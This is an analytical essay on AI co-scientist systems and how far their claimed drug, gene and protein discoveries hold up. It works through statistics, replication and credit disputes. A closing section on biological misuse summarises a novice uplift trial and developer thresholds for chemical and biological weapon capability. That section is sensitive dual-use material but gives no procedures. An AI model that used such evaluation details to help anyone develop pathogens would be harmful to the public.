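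A language model picks the winner of each match, whereas in chess the rules determine it. The model does this after a simulated debate of several turns for the top hypotheses, or a single quick comparison for the others. If two proposed drugs are both useless against lung scarring, one still wins, and the ratings change by the same amounts as if it worked. If the model tends to choose hypotheses with a detailed mechanism, those hypotheses will rise whether or not the mechanism exists. A rating of 1,600 means that the model chose a hypothesis over most of the others it was compared with, but doesn't give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

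The judge's preference would still be useful if it closely tracked the truth, but there is little published evidence that it does. Gottweis and colleagues tested how well the system's reviews separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On their own dataset, a randomly chosen correct solution scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60% of the time with the Meta-review agent's help and 52% without it. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figure was about 65% when the reviewer could search the web. Guessing would give 50%. These tests covered the reviews rather than the tournament, but the tournament relies on the same kind of model.

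Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily the longer Co-Scientist ran. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign that quality improves with more computing. Quality may well improve, but the rise is weak evidence of it, because the Meta-review agent repeatedly passes the judge's criticisms to the other agents. Later hypotheses may therefore score higher partly because they are better suited to that judge.

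Human experts' judgments were less favorable, showing only a slight preference for Co-Scientist. Experts who had set 11 of the goals ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary Gemini and OpenAI models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Since four systems ranked without ties must average 2.5, the other three averaged about 2.55. The experts scored Co-Scientist's novelty at 3.64 out of 5 and its impact at 3.09. The researchers say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions. The other three models also date from around the start of 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the tournament would add to a current model.

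### The leukaemia tests

Google's researchers tested Co-Scientist on two medical problems and on a puzzle in bacterial genetics whose answer the collaborating scientists already knew. One of the medical problems was acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment.

For the first round, Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might work against cancers they weren't designed for. Oncologists received its 30 top-ranked candidates for AML and, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes involved in relapse, chose five: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. Scientists then tested these drugs on four cell lines from different types of AML and on a non-leukaemic control line, TK6. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells, and the other two did not.

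Whether three successes out of five is impressive depends on how many of the 30 candidates would have worked. If only three would have, five random picks would include all three about once in 400 tries. If 15 would have, five random picks would include two or three of them on average. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, especially drugs shortlisted for that purpose. The published article describes no comparison group of drugs chosen at random or by a scientist working alone, so we can't tell from the test how much the ranking, or the oncologists' choice, improved the odds.

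Binimetinib had the most striking result. Its IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum inhibition, was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four AML lines and much higher in the control. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. However, in an earlier phase II trial, binimetinib alone did little for patients with AML who had relapsed or hadn't responded to treatment, and whose cancers had a particular mutation. Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a separate analysis, it picked out frail, heavily treated patients, who are much closer to the group in the earlier trial. No trial in either group of patients supports these suggestions, and the earlier trial shows that a drug can be potent in cell lines but do little for patients.

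#### A candidate without earlier evidence

The second round was a harder test of the system's own contribution, because Co-Scientist had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against AML, and it received no expert feedback or extra data while doing so. Experts still reviewed its list and chose nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide for laboratory testing. Only KIRA6, which blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress, had much effect.

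| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| TK6 (non-leukaemic control) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 | about 5 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 | about 10 times less sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference as a possible "selective therapeutic window", a range of doses that would kill the cancer and spare healthy cells. The difference appeared in only one of the four AML lines. In two others, a dose high enough to halve leukaemia growth would damage the control cells more than the leukaemia. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. That could matter because KG-1a is a resistant type, but they proposed the explanation after the result, and it rests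 largely on one cell line. Testing KIRA6 on ten more lines, half of them primitive, would show fairly quickly whether the explanation holds.

The KIRA6 hypothesis wasn't entirely new either, because other scientists had already explored blocking IRE1α in AML, though not with this compound. Co-Scientist's own review correctly noted this and rated the hypothesis as only moderately novel.

#### Drug combinations

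Co-Scientist also proposed combinations of two or three drugs, and the researchers tested seven of these. Choosing combinations is a sensible task for such a system because there are far more than any laboratory could screen. A list of 2,300 drugs yields about 2.6 million pairs and two billion triples.

The researchers tested the combinations on two leukaemia cell lines. In MOLM-13 cells, the combinations were mostly synergistic, meaning that the drugs had a greater effect together than their separate effects would predict. Results were mixed in KG-1a cells, where some drugs weakened each other. The researchers report no parallel test on healthy cells. Drugs that reinforce each other against leukaemia might also reinforce each other's damage to the healthy bone marrow a patient needs to survive.

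All of these were experiments on cell lines, each repeated three times. A tumour in a patient sits among other cells that can shield it, and the body may break a drug down before it gets there. The next steps would be tests on cells taken from patients, then animals, then a safety trial, and only after that a trial against existing treatment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper about matching scientific claims to evidence, gives a fair wording for what Google has shown: the system generated candidates that "received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". (In vitro means outside a living body, here in a dish.)

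### The liver fibrosis test

Liver fibrosis is scarring that follows long-term injury, for example from alcohol or a virus, and it contributes to about a million deaths a year. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Co-Scientist. Stanford University led the study, and a large group of the researchers were Google employees. It is the better of the two medical tests because it included a human competitor.

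The team asked Co-Scientist for hypotheses about epigenomic changes in fibrosis. These changes in how cells package and mark their DNA affect which genes a cell uses without altering the genes themselves. From the top-ranked hypotheses, experts chose three proteins or protein families for drugs to block: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. Gary Peltz, one of the Stanford scientists, chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, after reading the literature.

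The researchers tested drugs against all five targets in human liver organoids, tiny clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. Organoids contain several types of liver cell and can form thick collagen fibres, which earlier cell cultures couldn't. The researchers used a protein called TGFβ to make the organoids scar. Some organoids got no TGFβ, some got TGFβ alone, and others got TGFβ with drugs already known to prevent scarring. These controls let the researchers distinguish a drug that didn't work from an experiment that had failed.

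Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets prevented scarring at doses that weren't toxic to the organoids. All three BRD4 inhibitors worked, as did vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs. Vorinostat also prevented 91% of the changes in DNA packaging that TGFβ caused, compared with 43% for a BRD4 inhibitor. The DNMT1 inhibitor had no benefit and was toxic. The drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't work.

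Two of the AI's three targets succeeded, and neither of the scientist's two did. If success had nothing to do with who chose the target, there would still be a three in ten chance that both successes were among the AI's choices. One scientist's two choices also can't represent what other liver researchers would have picked. A convincing comparison would need perhaps 20 targets from Co-Scientist and 20 from a panel of specialists, tested in organoids by people who don't know who chose each target.

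Peltz had evidence for choosing EZH2, since drugs that block it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The mouse and organoid results therefore conflict, and only trials in patients can show which model better predicts a drug's effect in people. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the field's failure so far to poor laboratory models, in which many drugs looked promising before failing in trials.

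The organoid result adds to earlier evidence for vorinostat. Other researchers had already found that it made scar-forming liver cells less active in culture and reduced fibrosis in rodents. These findings make the hypothesis less surprising but more likely to be true, a common tradeoff in this kind of work. If a co-scientist proposes only ideas with no existing evidence, most of them will fail.

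Much more work is needed before anyone could treat a patient. The researchers added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether it prevents scarring. Patients usually already have a scarred liver when they seek treatment, so the drug would have to stop or reverse existing damage. The organoids also had no immune cells, which play a large part in many liver diseases. Vorinostat's approval as a cancer drug gives researchers a head start on assessing its safety, but side effects that cancer patients accept for some months may be unacceptable to people who would need the drug for years.

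### Robin and the loop through the laboratory

Robin appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Co-Scientist, 19 May 2026. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both groups mostly tested simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". The main difference is that Robin analyses the laboratory data and uses the result to propose the next experiment, while Co-Scientist's developers leave that analysis to people.

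Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Robin*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article. A person types the name of a disease, and the Robin system writes questions about it and sends them to Crow, an agent that searches the literature. Robin uses the answers to list ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test that could measure a drug's effect on it. A language model compares these in pairs and picks one. Robin then proposes 30 drugs, a second literature agent, Falcon, writes a report on each, and another tournament ranks them. This tournament has the same weakness as Google's, because a language model again judges the candidates.

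FutureHouse tried this on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in rich countries. The retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer behind the eye's light-sensing cells, clears away their debris by swallowing it. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make RPE cells swallow more. The team tested five of Robin's top candidates, and one of them, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

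The results from Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, vary from run to run, so it can analyse the same data ten times and look for a consensus. After the first experiment, Robin suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 switches on. Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells and a possible new target for treatment. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has already approved for glaucoma.

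The loop had modest success here. A laboratory result changed what the system proposed, and the next drug appeared to do better than the last. But once Y-27632 had worked, trying other drugs that block the same enzyme was an obvious next step for any pharmacologist. Ripasudil was also the best of ten in one experiment, and picking the top result usually overstates the true effect somewhat. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison with Y-27632 would need other doses and longer exposure.

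The size of ripasudil's effect is in serious doubt. In Finch's analysis, the drug increased swallowing 7.5-fold compared with the solvent alone. When a person analysed the experiment, the increase was 1.75-fold. The drug worked in both analyses, but the size of the effect can depend heavily on choices made in the analysis, such as which signals to count as live single cells and which as debris. Repeating an analysis ten times protects against one odd run, but not against a poor choice that all ten runs share.

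#### How much did Robin do itself?

The abstract of the *Nature* article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), describes Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate novel therapeutic candidates". "Autonomously" is too strong for what the preprint describes. People chose the disease, decided which of the ranked drugs to test and did all the laboratory work. They gave the cells fluorescent beads to swallow instead of the natural material Robin had suggested, which wasn't readily available. Finch also relied heavily on instructions from specialists to produce reliable analyses. Robin did produce the hypotheses, the overall plan and the main analyses.

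The *Nature* version adds a second drug, KL001, and reports that both it and ripasudil worked in vitro. FutureHouse (2025) says that KL001 acts on the cells' daily rhythm and that nobody has given it to humans. The organisation also reports further validation in RPE stem cells taken directly from human tissue, which are a better model than a long-established cell line. The claim of novelty for ripasudil is narrow, because *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had already tested the drug on these cells for a different effect.

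The preprint's experiments exposed the cells to the drug for an hour and then to the beads for three hours, whereas macular degeneration develops over years. Nobody has yet shown that making RPE cells engulf more material would save anyone's sight. Ripasudil treats glaucoma by acting near the front of the eye, but the RPE is at the back, so researchers would need to find out whether enough of the drug gets there. Ripasudil's safety record should shorten some of this work. Researchers would have to start from the beginning with KL001, which has no such record.

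### Kosmos and the loop through a dataset

Several of Robin's developers also worked on Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which takes a different approach. Kosmos starts with a research goal and a dataset that scientists have already collected, then runs long cycles of literature search and data analysis. The agents for these two tasks share a structured record of what the system has found so far, which the developers call a world model. Each cycle adds to this record, and Kosmos uses it to decide what to investigate next. Finally, it writes a report whose statements cite either a paper or the code behind an analysis.

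Without the shared record, a long run would tend to become incoherent, because an agent in the fifteenth cycle would have no access to what another had ruled out in the third. But an error in the record can persist and mislead later cycles. If an agent in an early cycle misreads a difference between two batches of samples as an effect of disease, agents in later cycles may search for and find papers that explain the supposed effect.

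All three systems work in loops, but they differ in the information each round adds. Co-Scientist's tournament adds only text, either from the literature or from the model. This can expose a contradiction or a forgotten paper, but more rounds won't reveal whether an untested drug works in a cell. Robin's loop adds a new measurement each time, so it runs only as fast as people can do the experiments. Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, which would add measurements to its loop too.

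Kosmos can test a hypothesis on real data within one run, which is much faster than waiting for an experiment, but it uses the same data however long it runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a system tests 200 hypotheses on one dataset, ten of them are true, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, it will find eight of the true hypotheses but also report nine or ten false ones, so more than half of its findings will be wrong. Statistical corrections can reduce this problem. The usual remedy is to check each finding on data that played no part in suggesting it. For a finding about a disease, that often means using samples from other patients. For a possible treatment, it means running an experiment, because a dataset can show that a protein is more common in scarred lungs without showing that blocking it would help patients breathe.

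## When a machine-generated finding counts as a discovery

An AI co-scientist has made a discovery if its claim is true and new, the evidence goes beyond a few selected successes, and the system contributed an identifiable part of the work. A claim can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a system might propose a correct mechanism that specialists have known about for years, or a new one that turns out to be false. Biologists might also make a real discovery while using a language model only for clerical work, in which case most of the credit belongs to them.

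### Truth and the audit of Kosmos

Each statement in a Kosmos report cites its source, so other people can check the statements one at a time. Mitchener and colleagues had expert scientists check 102 statements.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

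Suppose Kosmos were studying the retired joiner's disease. A data-analysis statement might be that a certain protein is twice as common in scarred lung samples as in healthy ones. A literature statement might be that an earlier paper linked the protein to collagen. An interpretation might be that the protein drives the scarring, and only that statement would be called a discovery. The overall figure of 79% therefore overstates how often Kosmos is right about interpretations, which matter most. The interpretation figure of 11 out of 19 is also imprecise, as it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

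The marking procedure probably helped Kosmos a little, because experts got clarifications that someone reading a Kosmos report alone would not. Experts could at first mark a statement as supported, refuted or unsure. If an expert was unsure because the statement was malformed or lacked information, the organisers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

For data analysis, "supported" also means less than "true". It means that an expert who went back to the data agreed with the statement. That expert could correctly confirm a difference between two batches of samples even if the difference has nothing to do with disease.

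### An effect in cells and an effect in patients

Google's laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's drug candidates can show whether a drug slows the growth of KG-1a leukaemia cells in a dish, but not whether it helps people with leukaemia. Showing clinical efficacy requires evidence that patients who take the drug do better than similar patients who don't. A drug can work well in cells and still fail to help patients much. Binimetinib, for example, was potent in cell lines but did little for patients in an earlier trial.

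News reports often conflate the two claims. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, is careful to describe the liver result as anti-fibrotic activity "in a laboratory model". Company executives have been less careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that his company's AI had led the discovery of a molecular machine that might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* notes that the researchers hadn't determined what the viral sequences do, and quotes the geneticist Aaron Engelhart, who said the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". Even so, shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

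### How many positive results are true

Even the modest claim about cells may be false, because a laboratory that tests many hypotheses has the same problem as a system that runs many tests on one dataset. With 1,000 hypotheses, 5% of them true, and an assay (a laboratory test) that has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 40 true hypotheses and 47 or 48 false ones test positive, so about 46% of the positive results are true. If π is the share of hypotheses that are true, Bayes' theorem gives:

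P(true | positive) = 0.80π / (0.80π + 0.05(1 − π))

If a second laboratory independently repeats every positive test with the same power and false-positive rate, it confirms 32 of the 40 true results and two or three of the false ones. About 93% of the results that pass both tests are then true, but the two laboratories together have missed 18 of the 50 true hypotheses.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Positive results per 1,000 tests | True after one positive test | True after two |
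|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 88 | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 200 | 80% | 98% |

A co-scientist that selects hypotheses well raises the share of tested hypotheses that are true (lower rows in this table). If that share rose from 5% to 20%, the same assay would give more positive results, and a much larger proportion of them would be true.

The gain from replication depends on the second test being independent. Suppose half of the 48 false positives come from a fault that both laboratories share, such as a contaminated drug sample or a cell line that reacts to almost anything. Those 24 will test positive again, and only about 56% of the twice-confirmed results will be true. Repeating an experiment three times in the same week with the same materials, as cell biologists commonly do, mostly guards against pipetting errors. A second laboratory that buys its own drug and grows its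 own cells provides a much better check.

#### Why the failures need publishing

A laboratory that tests 20 false hypotheses at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of getting at least one positive result. Readers can mistake that result for a discovery unless the laboratory also publishes the other 19, which would show that one positive in 20 is what chance alone would produce.

Readers who have the failures as well as the successes can also estimate how well the system chooses hypotheses, which they couldn't do from the successes alone. Under the assumptions above, the expected share of positive tests is 0.05 + 0.75π. If 20% of the tests are positive, about 20% of the hypotheses are probably true. If only 5% are positive, there is no sign that any of the hypotheses are true.

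*Claude accelerates protein design* reports Anthropic's failures as well as its successes on a related task. Anthropic's models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets, and more than 20% of the designs worked in laboratory tests. The success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so reporting only the best target would have been accurate but very misleading.

Selection can also happen before any laboratory work, because a model may give a different answer each time it tries a problem. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research*, Claude attempted each problem in BioMysteryBench, a test of data analysis, five times. Problems it solved only once or twice accounted for a much larger share of its correct answers on the problems human experts found difficult than on the easier ones. A model that is right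 20% of the time has a 67% chance of being right at least once in five tries. Repeated tries are useful if a cheap test can identify the right answer, but otherwise the scientist has five answers and no good way to choose between them.

### Novelty and the bacterial gene-transfer puzzle

Google's best-known example of a discovery by Co-Scientist concerns cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands). These are stretches of bacterial DNA that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A cf-PICI can make its own head but has no tail. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs had got into so many species of bacteria, even though a phage's tail normally fits only certain hosts. They found by experiment that cf-PICIs can use tails from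 many phages, which lets them enter many hosts.

The team had not published its findings when it put the question to Co-Scientist. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that the scientists chose a question they had already worked on so that they could compare the answers. They gave the system background on the problem and earlier papers. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range.

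Penadés said he was shocked because the system couldn't have found the answer in any public source. He said its other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his team had begun work on one they had never considered. Google's researchers say the system proposed the mechanism independently, and describe it as an assistive technology that could draw on decades of open literature.

Sceptics point out that one of the papers the system received, the team's own from 2023, had already reported that cf-PICIs spread by taking phage tails. At the time, the scientists thought an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later learned that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has accepted much of this criticism. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system put the bits together.

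The two accounts are compatible. Nobody had published the conclusion that these elements steal many kinds of tail, but it was a short step from knowing that they steal tails and turn up in many species. Co-Scientist may have taken that step because it wasn't constrained by an assumption that had held the researchers back. A system that ignores limits experts take for granted will sometimes be right where they are wrong, but it will also propose many things they have good reason to rule out. One success doesn't show which happens more often.

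According to the full headline of Dolan's article, the mystery "took humans a decade". Comparing that with Co-Scientist's two days is unfair to the scientists, because the decade included much of the work described in the papers Co-Scientist used, and all the experiments that showed its top hypothesis was correct. Without those experiments, the scientists would have had five plausible hypotheses ranked by a language model.

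Strictly speaking, Co-Scientist didn't discover the mechanism, because Penadés's team already knew it. The case is better evidence that the system can reach a true conclusion that isn't in the literature, because laboratory work had confirmed the answer before anyone asked the question. But it is only one question, chosen by one team. A stronger test would collect unpublished results from, say, 50 laboratories, give the system only the papers available beforehand, and count how often it ranks the correct answer first. Specialists from neighbouring fields should get the same papers and questions for comparison.

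### Credit and the enzyme dispute

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that the company's model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new system in phages, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The title compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that contains repeated stretches of DNA and became the basis of gene editing.

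The search began with reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples and asked it to look for interesting new ones in public databases. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an odd enzyme in a jumbo phage, an unusually large type of phage. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for human review.

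*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of units, each about 200 DNA letters long. During infection, the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but the system's function is unknown.

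In a passage quoted by PJ Media's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme "had been identified in previous studies" but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner protein.

#### The Copenhagen group's account

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he briefly advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group found the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group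 hadn't published any of this, but it had shared drafts of a paper and of Mestre's dissertation with Claude, which it used for code, manuscripts and administration.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier *published* work on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

Mestre has the better case on novelty. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that documented his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who wasn't part of either team, said many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic's statement about published work can also be true. By the usual convention, the first to publish gets priority, so Anthropic has a claim to that, but the description "the first to notice" seems wrong.

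The more serious suspicion is that Mestre's own drafts led Claude to the answer, but the evidence for it is weak. Mestre finds it suspicious that the agents located something so rare so quickly, and that they used the same 2022 experiment on phage RNA that his group had analysed a year earlier. But 950 agents working for 21 hours could amount to nearly 20,000 hours of searching, and anyone who wanted to know whether a phage's repeats produce RNA would look for existing RNA data. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he couldn't demonstrate that it had.

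He now thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. This is a reasonable objection. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists or experts in the field, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Such specialists know which enzyme family is likely to contain something interesting and which five examples to supply. The Irish Times reports that the team didn't publish its exact prompts.

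Claude still seems to have made an identifiable contribution. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show an agent reading the raw DNA and recognising the unusual repeats, which a standard search for predefined features would have missed. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how Claude noticed the pattern, but much weaker evidence about why the agent thought this particular enzyme deserved a closer look, which is where any influence from Mestre's drafts would matter.

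Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts and full transcripts, letting an outside auditor check the training data for Mestre's text, and rerunning the search with a model trained before he shared his drafts. If the older model also found the array, the suspicion about the drafts would mostly disappear. People without the specialists' training could write the instructions for another run to test how much the specialists contributed.

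The dispute makes the finding itself more credible, because if the two groups really worked independently, they have found the same pattern twice. However, they relied partly on the same experiment, so their agreement would not reveal a fault in that experiment's data.

#### The vault proteins

Anthropic's next biological result, in November 2026, raised the question of credit again. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles of unknown function that scientists had previously found in animals and other complex organisms. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), relaying a report in *Science*, says that the researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria and in phages. The researchers could purify protein from 15 of the candidates,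 and seven of those formed vault-like particles. They also worked out the three-dimensional structure of one particle, which has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault.

The experiments probably matter more here than the search. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, said that earlier work contained hints of vault proteins in bacteria and phages, and that the real advance was showing that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month before, found it hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's money. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes produced useless ideas. Like the ART paper, the work is a preprint.

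### Comparing AI and human hypotheses

Many disputes about credit would matter less if research had shown that laboratories with an AI co-scientist make more correct findings than laboratories without one. The liver organoid study began to test this, but it compared only three targets from the AI with two from one scientist.

eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports a more dramatic comparison. By Anthropic's account, 40% of its model's designs stuck to a protein called RBX1, while human entrants in an earlier contest managed 3.7%. The laboratory measurement is objective, but the two sides didn't compete at the same time under the same rules, and a contest may attract beginners as well as experts. These are also designs for a known target, whereas a hypothesis has to say which target is worth hitting.

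The best comparison comes from computer science. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. Reviewers who didn't know the source then scored the finished projects. The model's ideas had scored higher than the experts' before execution, but their scores fell significantly more afterward, and the lead disappeared. If the same happens in biology, experts' ratings of a co-scientist's untested hypotheses will tend to be too high.

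A biological version would need the same blinding, with all the hypotheses rewritten in one style. It would also need about 200 hypotheses from each side to tell a 20% success rate from a 10% one, according to the formula used to size clinical trials. That is feasible for protein binding, which a laboratory can test in bulk, but much harder for liver organoids.

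## Biological misuse of capable research assistants

Help with biology is dual use when it can serve either treatment or harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". A co-scientist that finds papers, plans experiments and works out why one failed could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon, and it is often impossible to tell from a question which one the user is working on.

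The danger depends on the user's expertise. A novice needs help with nearly everything and may not notice the model's mistakes, while an expert can discard bad suggestions and needs much less help, perhaps only some knowledge from a neighbouring speciality. A model might therefore add little to what a novice can do and a lot to what an expert team can do, or the reverse.

A model can explain how an experiment should go, but carrying it out also takes skills that come with practice, such as keeping cells alive for weeks. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the US research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still need materials, a working agent and a way to release it.

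### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical ability directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

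The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless type of virus found in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

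Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes in total provide very little evidence on whether LLMs helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured the LLM group. In growing human cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

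#### What the interval allows

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

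If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the trial's best estimate is that 28% would succeed with an LLM. The interval runs from 15%, which would mean the LLM reduced success, to 52%, so the trial is compatible with no benefit and with a large one. It is fairly good evidence against a tenfold increase on an average task, although help could be decisive at one step without raising the average much.

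That upper limit applies only to the models, people and eight-week period of the trial. Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 came out, and developers have since replaced every model in the trial. Newer systems make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people are getting better at using them. An agent that checks its own work might also help novices get past the errors that stopped these participants. Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate.

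Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. These conditions are a reason not to treat a completed task as a completed weapon. To measure how much a 2026 model would help, researchers would have to repeat the trial with a current model and several times as many participants.

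### How developers rate their own models

Developers can't run an eight-week trial before every release, so they set thresholds and use faster tests to judge whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy *known* weapons. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop *novel* weapons.

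Anthropic treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities and says that none has reached CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic released its newest model, Mythos 5.2, in November and again judged it to be below CB-2.

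A model can give such actors significant help and still fall short of the CB-2 threshold because of how the threshold is worded. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, CB-2 used to describe help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that the model could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. This seems to raise the threshold, though Anthropic calls it a clarification. The June judgement would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

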